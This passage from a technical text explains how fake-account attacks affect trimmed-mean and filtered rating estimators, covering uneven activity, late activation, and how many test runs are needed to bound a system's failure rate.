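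The most harmful attack depends on the estimator. A trimmed mean can rise only if at least one of its input values rises, so when the data are clicks, no strategy promotes an item more than clicking on it every time. Extreme ratings are therefore the worst case, and a system that relies only on trimmed means can be tested without the finer steps of the imitation test. A filter removes extreme accounts, so milder attacks can do more damage, and the operator has to search for the most harmful level. If N is below the theoretical minimum, every method will fail the imitation test against a well-designed attack, and the operator needs more data.

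Uneven activity is easy to overlook because the false accounts need not do anything unusual. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts are false and all of them reach N interactions, but only 60% of the honest ones do. The false accounts are then 1,000 of the 6,400 accounts that reach N, or 15.6%. By the earlier calculation, a trimmed mean set to 10% would have about three times the error the operator planned for.

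Late activation matters most for systems that carry decisions over from one round to the next. Within a single round it weakens the attack, because the honest interactions remain in the account's average. An account that clicks half the time for 20 interactions and always for the next 20 has an average of 0.75 instead of 1. But a system that has already classified an account as reliable, or that never reconsiders a rejected item, may be unable to correct the mistake.

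The operator should repeat each test with the true corrupted share set to zero, the assumed α and 1.5α. The last case shows how quickly the protection weakens if the estimate was too low. A system that passes 50 out of 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 6% under that attack, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%.
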